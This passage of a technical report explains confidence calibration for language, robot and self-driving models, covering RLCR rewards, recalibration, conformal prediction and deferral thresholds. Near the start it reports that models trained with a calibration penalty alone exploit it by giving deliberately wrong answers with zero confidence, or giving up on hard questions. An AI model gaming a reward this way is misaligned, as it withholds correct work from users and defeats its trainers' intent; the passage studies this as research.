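| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², so the answer most likely to be right also gets the highest average reward. This reward still gives the model no incentive to say "I don't know" if that counts as wrong, but it does encourage the model to report low confidence when it guesses. The model would give the pharmacy's closing time with a confidence of 0.05.

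In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect this reward to the threshold scoring of Kalai and colleagues. They prove that summing the threshold scores over all thresholds t, with any positive weights that keep the sum finite, gives a reward that favours both the best answer and honest confidence. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward.

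The relative weight of the correctness reward and the Brier penalty matters. With the penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only the penalty, and its accuracy on every test fell to almost zero. If the correctness reward is included but the penalty counts double, an answer with probability p of being correct earns at most p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong.

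This happened in training too. On questions about supplied texts, some of which the researchers had removed, training with the doubled penalty gave lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. It fell to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. We can therefore use theory to identify a reward that a model could exploit, but not to predict whether the model will exploit it in a particular training run.

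Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, ECE was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR. On mathematics, it was 0.26 and 0.10 respectively. They then tested the models trained on the paragraph questions on six other tasks, where ECE averaged 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. This is a large improvement, but a passenger still could not rely on confidence that is off by an average of 21 percentage points. On these unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model also sometimes assigned contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

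RLCR's written analysis of uncertainty raised the average response length from 113 to 249 tokens, and the extra time this takes matters in a car. When the researchers told the trained model to omit the analysis, ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

### Is the conflict with accuracy fundamental?

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward has a deeper problem, which they call a "fundamental gradient conflict". A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. For one question, let a be the model's average accuracy over the answers it might sample, and c its average confidence. The calibration loss ℓ grows as c rises further above a. Let φ be the confidence attached to an individual answer. The proposition has two main assumptions:

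- The model is overconfident, so c > a.
- Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance Cov(Y, φ) is positive.

It then follows that

⟨∇a, −∇ℓ⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(Y, φ) < 0.

The brackets denote an inner product under the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. The inner product is negative when two directions partly oppose each other. Intuitively, making right answers more likely moves probability towards the answers with higher confidence. This raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it.

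The proposition concerns the direction of small updates to shared weights. It shows that the direction that reduces confidence fastest also reduces accuracy at first, but some of the many other directions lower confidence without changing the answers. The proposition does not rule out a model that is both accurate and calibrated. The RLCR reward is highest for such a model, and corrections made after training can lower every stated confidence without changing any answers.

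The proof also holds accuracy fixed when calculating the calibration gradient, but accuracy rises during training, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the example car's model is right half the time on some question, with an average confidence of 0.9 and a standard deviation in confidence of 0.08. The variance of Y is 0.25, and its covariance with confidence is at most 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. A small step along the accuracy gradient changes accuracy in proportion to the variance and confidence in proportion to the covariance. Confidence therefore rises by at most 0.16 points for every point of accuracy gained, so the model becomes less overconfident overall. This fits the fall in ECE that Ma and colleagues measured under ordinary training.

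### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that is useful even if the conflict is not fundamental. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward only to the confidence tokens. Both rewards still update the same weights, so the method reduces interference but can't rule it out.

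The second reward is −|q − T|, where the target T is the average of the accuracy of the group of sampled answers and the correctness of this answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If six of eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the signal steadier than a single outcome would be, and including the answer's own correctness trains the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

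The model trained this way averaged 60.8% accuracy across the five mathematics tests, about the same as the 60.4% from ordinary GRPO. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary GRPO. The team instead compares it with 0.435 for the model before any reinforcement learning, which is a less fair comparison. When they removed the separation between the two signals and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is their best evidence that mixing the signals does harm in practice.

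However, their reward uses the absolute difference, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper score. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and cannot tell which of its answers are right. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones. Stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, but stating 0.85 gives only 0.15, so the reward encourages overconfidence. An engineer could keep the separate rewards and replace the absolute difference with the squared difference between the stated confidence and the answer's own outcome.

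### How much accuracy a calibration reward costs

The studies' results conflict on how training with the RLCR reward affects accuracy. The table compares the accuracy of models trained with this reward and models rewarded only for correctness.

| | Correctness only | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, several paragraphs | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
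| Tan and colleagues, supplied texts | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Tan and colleagues, difficult mathematics, medium level | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, programming problems | 32.0% | 26.7% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the prompt. In their mathematics comparison, Ma and colleagues measured the ordinary model's 60.4% accuracy by asking it only for an answer. When they also asked for its confidence, its accuracy dropped to 57.4%, and the loss from RLCR shrank from 3.9 points to 0.9. The ordinary model had never trained with that longer prompt, so this comparison probably understates the loss, just as the first overstates it.

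The choice of questions matters too. With the same prompt, RLCR did better than ordinary training on three of the five tests and worse on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year. The larger loss, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 edition, amounts to about two problems.

RLCR's reward may also hurt performance on hard questions. When the model states a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1.8 more than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1, it earns only 0.2 more. If only correctness is rewarded, the difference is 1 in both cases. RLCR may therefore do less to improve a model where it is weakest, although algorithms that rescale rewards within each group would weaken this effect. None of the three studies tests this explanation.

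A reward can meet every theoretical requirement and still hurt performance in training. Tan and colleagues tested one that penalizes overconfidence especially heavily. On the easiest of the difficult mathematics problems, the model scored 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their experiments, like most of the work on this question, used small models, so the effect on a 32-billion-parameter reasoner like Alpamayo's is unknown.

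Accuracy and calibration can also improve together. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had models generate ten answers to each question and ranked them by the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens in each answer. They then trained the models to prefer the higher-ranked answers, without telling them which were correct. Phi-2, a small, poorly calibrated model, improved from 54.5% to 61.1% on common-sense questions, while its ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.196. Gemma 2, which was better calibrated, gained 2.6 points on school mathematics, but its ECE rose slightly, from 0.122 to 0.125. Whether there is a trade-off seems to depend on the starting model as well as the reward.

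### Training agents to predict their own failures

An agent that acts needs a reward based on the outcome of the whole task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave a language model household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each step, the model output an action and its confidence that the task would eventually succeed. GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, so their outcomes can serve as labels without extra runs. The training combined a reward for success with a Brier reward for the confidence at every step.

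ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not fall. The AUROC of confidence in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10 across four versions of the reward. A control that learned only to write its confidence in the right format gained 0.02, which could be due to chance. Hathidara ran each version only once, so the differences between the four mean little.

Hathidara found that, from its first step, the model could identify tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The example car might similarly learn that unprotected turns are risky without detecting that the current turn is going badly. Its confidence would then be reasonable on average, but it would warn the passenger only weakly when a warning was needed.

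Robot models that output no words need another source of confidence. The prediction that gets the best total Brier score over a task is the chance of eventual success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this chance is what reinforcement learning calls the value function. Methods for estimating it already exist, and the estimate can be separate from the probabilities used to choose the action.

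Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, instead changes those probabilities. The experiment used OpenVLA, with the average probability of its seven action tokens as the confidence, as in the tests by Zollo and Zemel. Godwin paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, at nearly the same fraction of each attempt's length. With confidence c⁺ in the successful attempt and c⁻ in the failed one, the training loss was

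[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]².

The loss is zero once the successful attempt has at least 0.2 more confidence than the failed one. It depends only on the difference between the two confidences, so adding 0.1 to both doesn't change it. The model can therefore learn discrimination from this loss, but not that a confidence of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of success.

Godwin tested the result on 100 simulated cases and repeated the training three times.

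| | AUROC for failures | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, own confidence | 0.449 | 58% |
| Original model with a small readout | 0.644 | 58% |
| CalVLA, average of three runs | 0.739 | 55% |

The original model's confidence identified failures no better than guessing. CalVLA made it useful, but average task success fell by three points. The three runs succeeded in 58, 54 and 53 of 100 cases. Each success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop could be chance. A real drop is still plausible, because the same probabilities determine both the confidence and the action. Lowering the confidence of a chosen movement can make a different movement the most likely one. A language model with separate confidence tokens can more easily change its confidence without changing its answer.

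CalVLA's strongest competitor is the small readout, a linear formula with 4,097 parameters that predicts failure from the model's internal state and leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. CalVLA scored 0.096 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.202, so the comparison is not conclusive. On the 50 cases that Godwin used to choose between versions, the readout scored higher, at 0.703 against 0.630 for CalVLA. An engineer who had already proved how well a robot performs would have good reason to try the readout first.

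Godwin tested one robot model in one simulator and did not measure calibration, set an alarm threshold or try a recovery action. Training also needs recordings of failures, which are easy to collect in simulation but dangerous to collect with a real car.

### What is known about driving

No published study seems to compare a driving model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. Research on training planners with reinforcement learning has focused on a related problem, mode collapse, in which all the candidate paths become alike. *DIVER* (2025) adds a reward for differences between the paths. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) first compares only paths of the same general type, so that one type doesn't crowd out the others. It then gives any path that collides an advantage of −1 and raises all other negative advantages to zero, so that a safe but mediocre path isn't penalized.

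Rewarding a model for variety can make its calibration worse. In the scenes where human drivers pass the van 90% of the time and wait 10% of the time, two paths drawn at random from the human distribution differ in 18% of cases. If a model passes half the time and waits half the time, two of its paths differ in 50% of cases. A reward for variety would therefore favour this model over one that matches the human drivers, even though this model has a much worse energy score. A reward for good driving alone can instead leave too little variety. If passing gets a slightly higher reward than waiting, the model maximises its reward by always passing, and the spread of its paths no longer reflects any uncertainty.

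*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) is the closest test in driving. It used a frozen vision-language model to warn of danger while a separate driver trained in a simulator, and it calibrated the warning signal, not the driver's own confidence. The share of test episodes that ended in catastrophe went from 35% to 27% on easy roads, from 26% to 23% on medium ones and from 31% to 33% on hard ones. All three changes were within the variation between training runs.

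The rewards that work for answers would also help little with collision risk, because the Brier score barely changes when a model understates a rare risk. A logarithmic penalty is more sensitive, but it has no upper limit and can teach a model to give up on difficult questions. Tan and colleagues found no sign of models giving up when they gave the penalty a small weight and kept confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%. A car with that restriction could not report a collision risk below about 0.5%. A smaller weight would allow a wider range, but the model would still need to experience enough simulated collisions to learn from.

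The example car's team can use a calibration reward for answers, and perhaps for common driving events such as interventions. For collisions, it has to measure how each stage of training affects calibration. It could save the weights before and after reinforcement learning, run both versions on the same simulated scenes, and compare each version's predicted and observed numbers of collisions separately for night, rain and cyclists.

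## Recalibrating a finished model and keeping it calibrated when conditions change

Recalibration corrects a finished model's confidence without retraining it or changing its answers or actions. It often requires fitting only one or two numbers to held-out cases, which have known outcomes and weren't used in training.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature, so that option k gets the probability

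q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T).

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Suppose the example car's model gives probabilities of 0.90 for "cyclist", 0.08 for "pedestrian" and 0.02 for "parked van". At T = 2 these become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The label is still "cyclist", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the team can apply a temperature even if a supplier hides the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

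The team picks the temperature with the best average logarithmic score on the held-out cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found this single number surprisingly effective on most of the image and document datasets it tested. The paper suggests that the overconfidence the temperature corrects arises because a network that already classifies almost every training case correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

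Platt scaling works on a yes-or-no event, such as "this answer is right". If z is the logit for "yes", the corrected confidence is

q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The team fits a and b to the held-out cases. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling with two options is the special case where b is zero. If the car is right in only 30% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8, no temperature can correct this, because a positive logit stays positive and the confidence stays above 0.5. Platt scaling can lower the confidence to 0.3 by using b to shift the logit.

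Neither method reduces performance, because the model has already chosen its answer or path and the correction changes only the confidence reported with it. When a is positive, Platt scaling also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

Temperature scaling leaves the model's outputs unchanged only while nothing else uses the corrected probabilities. If engineers apply the new temperature when the model samples its text or actions, the outputs change. More flexible corrections can also change the model's top choice. Matrix scaling, for example, can do so because it mixes the logits of different options. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the top choice.

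Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies*, deliberately use recalibration to change which action a robot chooses. Their robot picks the action whose neighbourhood of similar actions has the highest total probability, and that total depends on the temperature. With a temperature fitted to 25 demonstrations per task, one model's success rate over 18 tasks rose from 38.2% to 41.4%. The same selection rule without the fitted temperature reached only 38.5%. Because this method changes the robot's actions, a team that used it in a car would have to test the driving again.

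Another risk is that the model makes no mistakes on a small set of held-out cases. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which means complete certainty. Likewise, if the example car's held-out drives contain no collisions, an unrestricted fit pushes the reported collision risk towards zero. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the correction from adding confidence, but it can't supply the missing evidence about collisions.

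### A separate correction for each domain

In the earlier test, the example car gave every output a confidence of 0.9, but 98% of its answers were correct and 82% of its driving attempts succeeded. The logit of 0.9 is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and the logit of 0.82 is 1.52, so driving needs a temperature of 2.20 / 1.52 = 1.45. The same calculation for language gives 0.56.

| | Stated confidence | Success rate | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence |
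|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.9 | 98% | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Driving | 0.9 | 82% | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| Pooled, equal numbers | 0.9 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

Fitting a single temperature to the pooled cases would change nothing, but fitting a separate temperature to each domain calibrates both. Real confidences vary from case to case, so one temperature per domain would calibrate them less exactly, but the procedure is the same.

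Some requests mix domains, such as a passenger asking whether it is safe to open the door. Suppose the corrected confidence is 0.95 that the car has detected everything moving near the door, and 0.98 that its sentence describes the scene correctly. If a good answer needs both, its chance of being right is between 0.93 and 0.95, however the two kinds of error are related. The lower limit is one minus the sum of the two error rates, and the upper limit is the smaller of the two confidences. Applying only the language correction would give 0.98 and understate the error rate by more than half. The best solution is to treat questions about doors as a separate domain and fit a correction to them.

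The domain can also be unclear. "Can you get past this van?" could be a question or an instruction. If a classifier gives a 70% chance of a question and 30% of an instruction, the team can use the weighted average of the two corrected confidences, 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.93. This is right on average only if the classifier is calibrated and ambiguous requests are no harder than clear ones, which is doubtful. Where an error could injure someone, the team would do better to report the lower figure, 0.82, and accept some underconfidence.

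### Two repairs for robot confidence

Zollo and Zemel used simulated household tasks to test two corrections designed for robot models. The first is meant to reduce the effect of an instruction's wording on the model's confidence. "Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" mean the same thing, but a model may assign a different probability to its first movement after each. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rewordings of every instruction, measured the robot model's confidence with each one, and averaged the results. The robot still acted on the original instruction, so the correction could not change its success rate.

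| Model and task suite | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

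Averaging confidence across rewordings cut OpenVLA's ECE by about 40% on two suites and 24% on the third, but did little for the other models. The Brier score improved by less than 5% everywhere, so averaging mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and added little information about which attempts would fail. After rewording, the first movement OpenVLA would have made matched the original exactly in all six motion dimensions in only 10% to 43% of cases. Most of the differences were small, but they mean that the average partly measures confidence in slightly different movements.

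The second repair applies Platt scaling to each dimension of a movement separately. With p_d as the probability of the chosen token in dimension d, the corrected confidence is

q = (1/D) Σ_d σ(a_d p_d + b_d),

where D is the number of dimensions. A gripper that opens or closes in nearly every demonstration can then get a different correction from a wrist that rarely rotates. Zollo and Zemel fitted the numbers on 20% of the trials and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Correcting each dimension consistently gave a lower ECE than one Platt correction for the whole movement, by almost 20% in some cases. It takes practically no extra time.

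### Reading success from a frozen model

Both of these repairs start from a confidence that the model already produces. A model that generates its path from noise, as Alpamayo does, has no token probabilities to correct. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, instead read confidence from the model's internal features, leaving its weights frozen. They first train a small network to recognise situations that resemble successful demonstrations:

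1. They give each moment of each successful demonstration a random list of +1s and −1s.
2. The small network learns to predict this list from the frozen model's features and the step number.
3. If n moments look the same to the network, its best prediction is the average of their n random lists. The squared length of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
4. A short output therefore means that the situation was common in successful demonstrations, and a long one means that it was rare.

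The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something. The method summarises the scores up to the current step, for instance by averaging them. Platt scaling, the only stage that needs recordings of failures, then converts the result into a chance of success.

The next table shows results during tasks with π0.5, a robot model that generates movements from noise.

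| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant equal to the past success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear formula on the same features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant has by far the lowest ECE, but it gives every attempt the same confidence. VLAConf has a slightly worse ECE than the linear formula but separates failures from successes much better. It is also fast, taking 65 milliseconds per estimate with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, compared with 713 for averaging over rewordings. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about ten metres in 713 milliseconds.

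The results on a physical robot arm are much weaker than they first appear. Huang and colleagues ran 151 attempts at three tasks. The last column below shows the Brier score obtained by giving every attempt at a task the same confidence, equal to that task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
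| Duck into a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant on any of the three tasks. The comparison favours the constant, because it uses success rates known only after the attempts. The sample is also small, with only about 50 attempts per task. Still, the good separation in simulation has yet to be confirmed on real hardware.

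### Adjusting confidence when inputs look abnormal

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and later ones come from the same distribution, so a correction fitted on dry summer days can be wrong in snow. Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf with changed lighting, cameras and layouts, but they refitted its Platt scaling for each changed set of tasks. Their good results show that a team can recalibrate after a change if it has new labelled cases, but a car entering its first snowstorm has none.

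One alternative is to let the correction depend on how unusual the input is. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tried this on a small physical car driving around an indoor track. A network estimated from one camera image whether the car would still be close enough to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. They then applied the temperature

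T = T₀ exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ),

where T₀ is the ordinary temperature and ρ and δ measure how abnormal the images and the car's motion are, from 0 to 1. To get ρ, a second network compresses each image and reconstructs it. Because this network has learned only from normal driving, it reconstructs unusual images badly.

In the earlier snow example, the car identified cyclists with 0.95 confidence but was right only 70% of the time. With T₀ = 1, w₁ = 1.25, ρ = 1 and δ = 0, the temperature is about 3.5, which lowers the confidence to 0.70. On a normal day, ρ is 0, so the confidence stays at 0.95.

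Mao and colleagues fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ on artificial disturbances such as fog and frost effects, then tested them on four others: darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays.

| Correction | Mean ECE under the four disturbances |
|---|---|
| None | 0.274 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best existing method they tested | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies of the image | 0.162 |
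| Averaging and image score ρ | 0.116 |
| Averaging, ρ and motion score δ | 0.116 |

The motion score did not change the average. A steering fault soon took the car to places where the camera image also looked unusual, so ρ already reflected the fault.

A higher temperature can only pull confidence towards 0.5, so it can't help enough if the model becomes wrong more often than right. It also doesn't restore lost information. In darkness, the AUROC of the original safety predictions fell from 0.944 to 0.676. Lower confidence makes the example car more careful in the dark, but may not help it identify which moments are dangerous.

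Identifying what is unfamiliar to the model also helps. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen robot model's internal features with those from its training demonstrations. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's state show which input is new. Scores taken after the model has combined its inputs can detect a new combination of familiar ones, such as a cyclist in snow when a driving model's training included cyclists and snow only separately. A model can succeed in an unfamiliar situation, so a team would still need outcomes from such situations to convert the scores into probabilities of failure.

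### Conformal prediction step by step

The corrections described so far make a reported probability more accurate but offer no guarantee. Conformal prediction instead builds a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing it over decades. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

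Suppose the example car's team has 99 held-out objects and wants sets of object labels that omit the correct label at most 10% of the time.

1. For each held-out object, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With n cases and an error target α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
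3. For a new object, include every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, this means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new object 0.60 for "cyclist", 0.25 for "pedestrian", 0.10 for "parked van" and 0.05 for "other", the set is "cyclist or pedestrian". The method also works for positions, where the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions and the set is a circle around the prediction. A robot can use such sets to decide when to ask for help, for example when the set contains more than one action.

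The guarantee comes from ranking 100 scores, the 99 held-out scores plus the score for the new object's correct label. If the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. A bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger and less useful.

The 90% is also an average over the held-out sets the team might have drawn. With any one set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

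The crucial assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the team collected its 99 objects on dry days, scores in snow will tend to be higher than the held-out scores. If 30% of the snow scores exceed the cut-off, coverage in snow is 70%, and the team cannot detect this from the calculation. Poor sampling can also break the assumption, for example if all 99 objects come from a single drive.

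### What 90% coverage can hide

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose the example car builds sets for 1,000 cases, of which 800 are language and 200 are driving. If 760 language sets and 140 driving sets contain the right answer, overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%. But coverage is 95% in language and only 70% in driving, where a miss is more dangerous.

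The team can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each domain from that domain's held-out cases. It can also separate night from day and wet roads from dry ones, as long as each group has enough cases. But it can't do this for every individual scene. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain that exact coverage for every input is impossible without further assumptions about the distribution. They look for achievable guarantees that are stronger than average coverage but weaker than exact coverage for each input.

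A passenger in a self-driving car can get a guarantee about a kind of question, but not about one particular moment, because camera images and speeds vary continuously and exactly the same scene practically never occurs twice. The held-out cases therefore contain no direct evidence about the model's errors in that scene, and the answer could be anything. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explains that a method promising exact coverage for every input would have to produce trivial sets. A set of all possible labels always contains the right one, but it doesn't help the car decide whether to brake.

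### Why rare harms need so many cases

The rank in step 2 limits how small the error target can be. The cut-off is finite only if the rank is no higher than the number of held-out cases:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Error target α | Held-out cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

The example team wanted at most one wrong answer in a million about doors, seat belts and stepping into the road. A conformal guarantee at that level would need at least 999,999 such questions with verified answers, and as many again for each group that needs its own guarantee. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every possible answer. Even with exactly that many, the cut-off would be the largest score, so one mislabelled case could make every set too large to be useful.

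For the target of one collision in 12 million manoeuvres, the team would need 11,999,999 held-out manoeuvres, or about a million kilometres of driving. A conformal set that contains the right position 90% of the time can still help the planner leave enough room for a cyclist, but it isn't evidence for a collision rate that low.

### Updating the cut-off on the road

Online versions of conformal prediction move the cut-off as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use a working error target α_t, which starts at or near the real target α and changes after every case:

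α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − m_t).

Here m_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.009, making the next set larger, while a success raises it by 0.001, making the next set slightly smaller. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

This gives the right long-run coverage even if conditions keep changing, because the working target can't drift forever. Once it falls to zero or below, the sets include every label and no miss can occur, so the target rises again. But with these values, the guarantee after 1,000 cases still allows the miss rate to be 9 percentage points off target, and it takes about 10,000 cases to bring this below one point. Long-run coverage also doesn't guarantee that the sets are useful, since a method that included every label nine times in ten and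 no label the tenth time would have 90% coverage too.

The method also adapts only after errors. Adding up the updates shows how many:

misses − α × cases = (starting target − final target) / γ.

Suppose the example car predicts where a cyclist will be in one second, and it begins to snow. To cover 90% of positions in snow, the car needs circles that would have covered 98% on dry roads, so the working target has to fall from 0.10 to 0.02. With γ = 0.01, this takes 0.08 / 0.01 = 8 more misses than the 10% target allows, where a miss means the cyclist was outside the predicted circle.

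A larger step size reduces this number but makes the sets unstable. At γ = 0.05, the same adjustment takes fewer than two extra misses. But three misses in a row, which can happen by chance, would push the working target from 0.10 to below zero, and the planner would have to assume the cyclist could be anywhere. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that a small step size makes adaptation slow, and lists several later methods that address the choice of step size.

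These methods work only if the car can check whether its predictions were right. It can compare a predicted position with its sensor readings one second later. It usually gets no feedback on its answer about a bridge, and if it fails to detect a cyclist, it has no prediction to check. Online updating is therefore best suited to frequent predictions that the car can check soon afterwards and that do little harm when wrong. Online updating can't keep a collision estimate calibrated in the same way, because the correction would come only after a collision.

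## Deciding when the agent should act, ask or stop

Confidence prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. When confidence is too low, the agent can defer, which means handing the decision to a person or a fallback. The example car's team has to decide how low confidence must be before the car defers, and what the car does next.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let c be the confidence that an action will succeed, L the loss if it fails and D the cost of deferring, with L and D in the same units. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − c) × L, so the agent should act if

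(1 − c) × L < D, which is the same as c > 1 − D/L.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for deferring, 10 for a wrong answer and 1,000 for a driving error. The car should then answer only when its confidence is above 0.9, and carry out a driving maneuver only when its confidence is above 0.999. A confidence of 0.95 is therefore enough to answer the passenger but far too low to pass the van, so any single threshold for the whole agent would be wrong in at least one domain.

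A high threshold leaves little room for miscalibration. Suppose the car states a confidence of 0.9995 for a manoeuvre that succeeds with probability 0.995. It goes ahead because it estimates an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for deferring. The true expected loss is 5. The confidence is wrong by only 0.0045, which most ECE limits would allow. The same error does almost no harm at the lower threshold for answers. If the stated confidence is 0.902 and the true probability is 0.8975, answering has an expected loss of 1.025, compared with 1 for deferring.

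Underconfidence leads to unnecessary deferrals. If the car's stated confidence is 0.998 when the true probability is 0.9999, deferring incurs a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. A model trained never to state more than 99.5% confidence, like the one Tan and colleagues tested, could never reach the driving threshold and would defer on every manoeuvre.

The rule weighs how bad an error would be against how bad deferring would be, but it doesn't limit the accident rate. If every manoeuvre had a true risk of 1 in 2,000 and the car reported it correctly, the car would always act, and it would make an error about every 167 kilometres. That may be tolerable if an error means a test driver has to step in. For collisions, the team's target was 1 in 12 million manoeuvres. To put the threshold there, the team would have to treat a collision as 12 million times as bad as deferring. It also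 could not collect enough cases to check a confidence that close to 1, so the rule works best for failures that are common enough to measure.

### Why a moving car can't just decline

The formula assumes that deferring is safe, which is nearly true for a chatbot. If the example car replies "I can't see that side, please check before you open the door", the passenger loses only a few seconds, whereas a mistake could injure a cyclist. The threshold for advice about doors should therefore be very high. With a penalty of 0.1 for deferring and a loss of 1,000 for a mistake, it is 0.9999.

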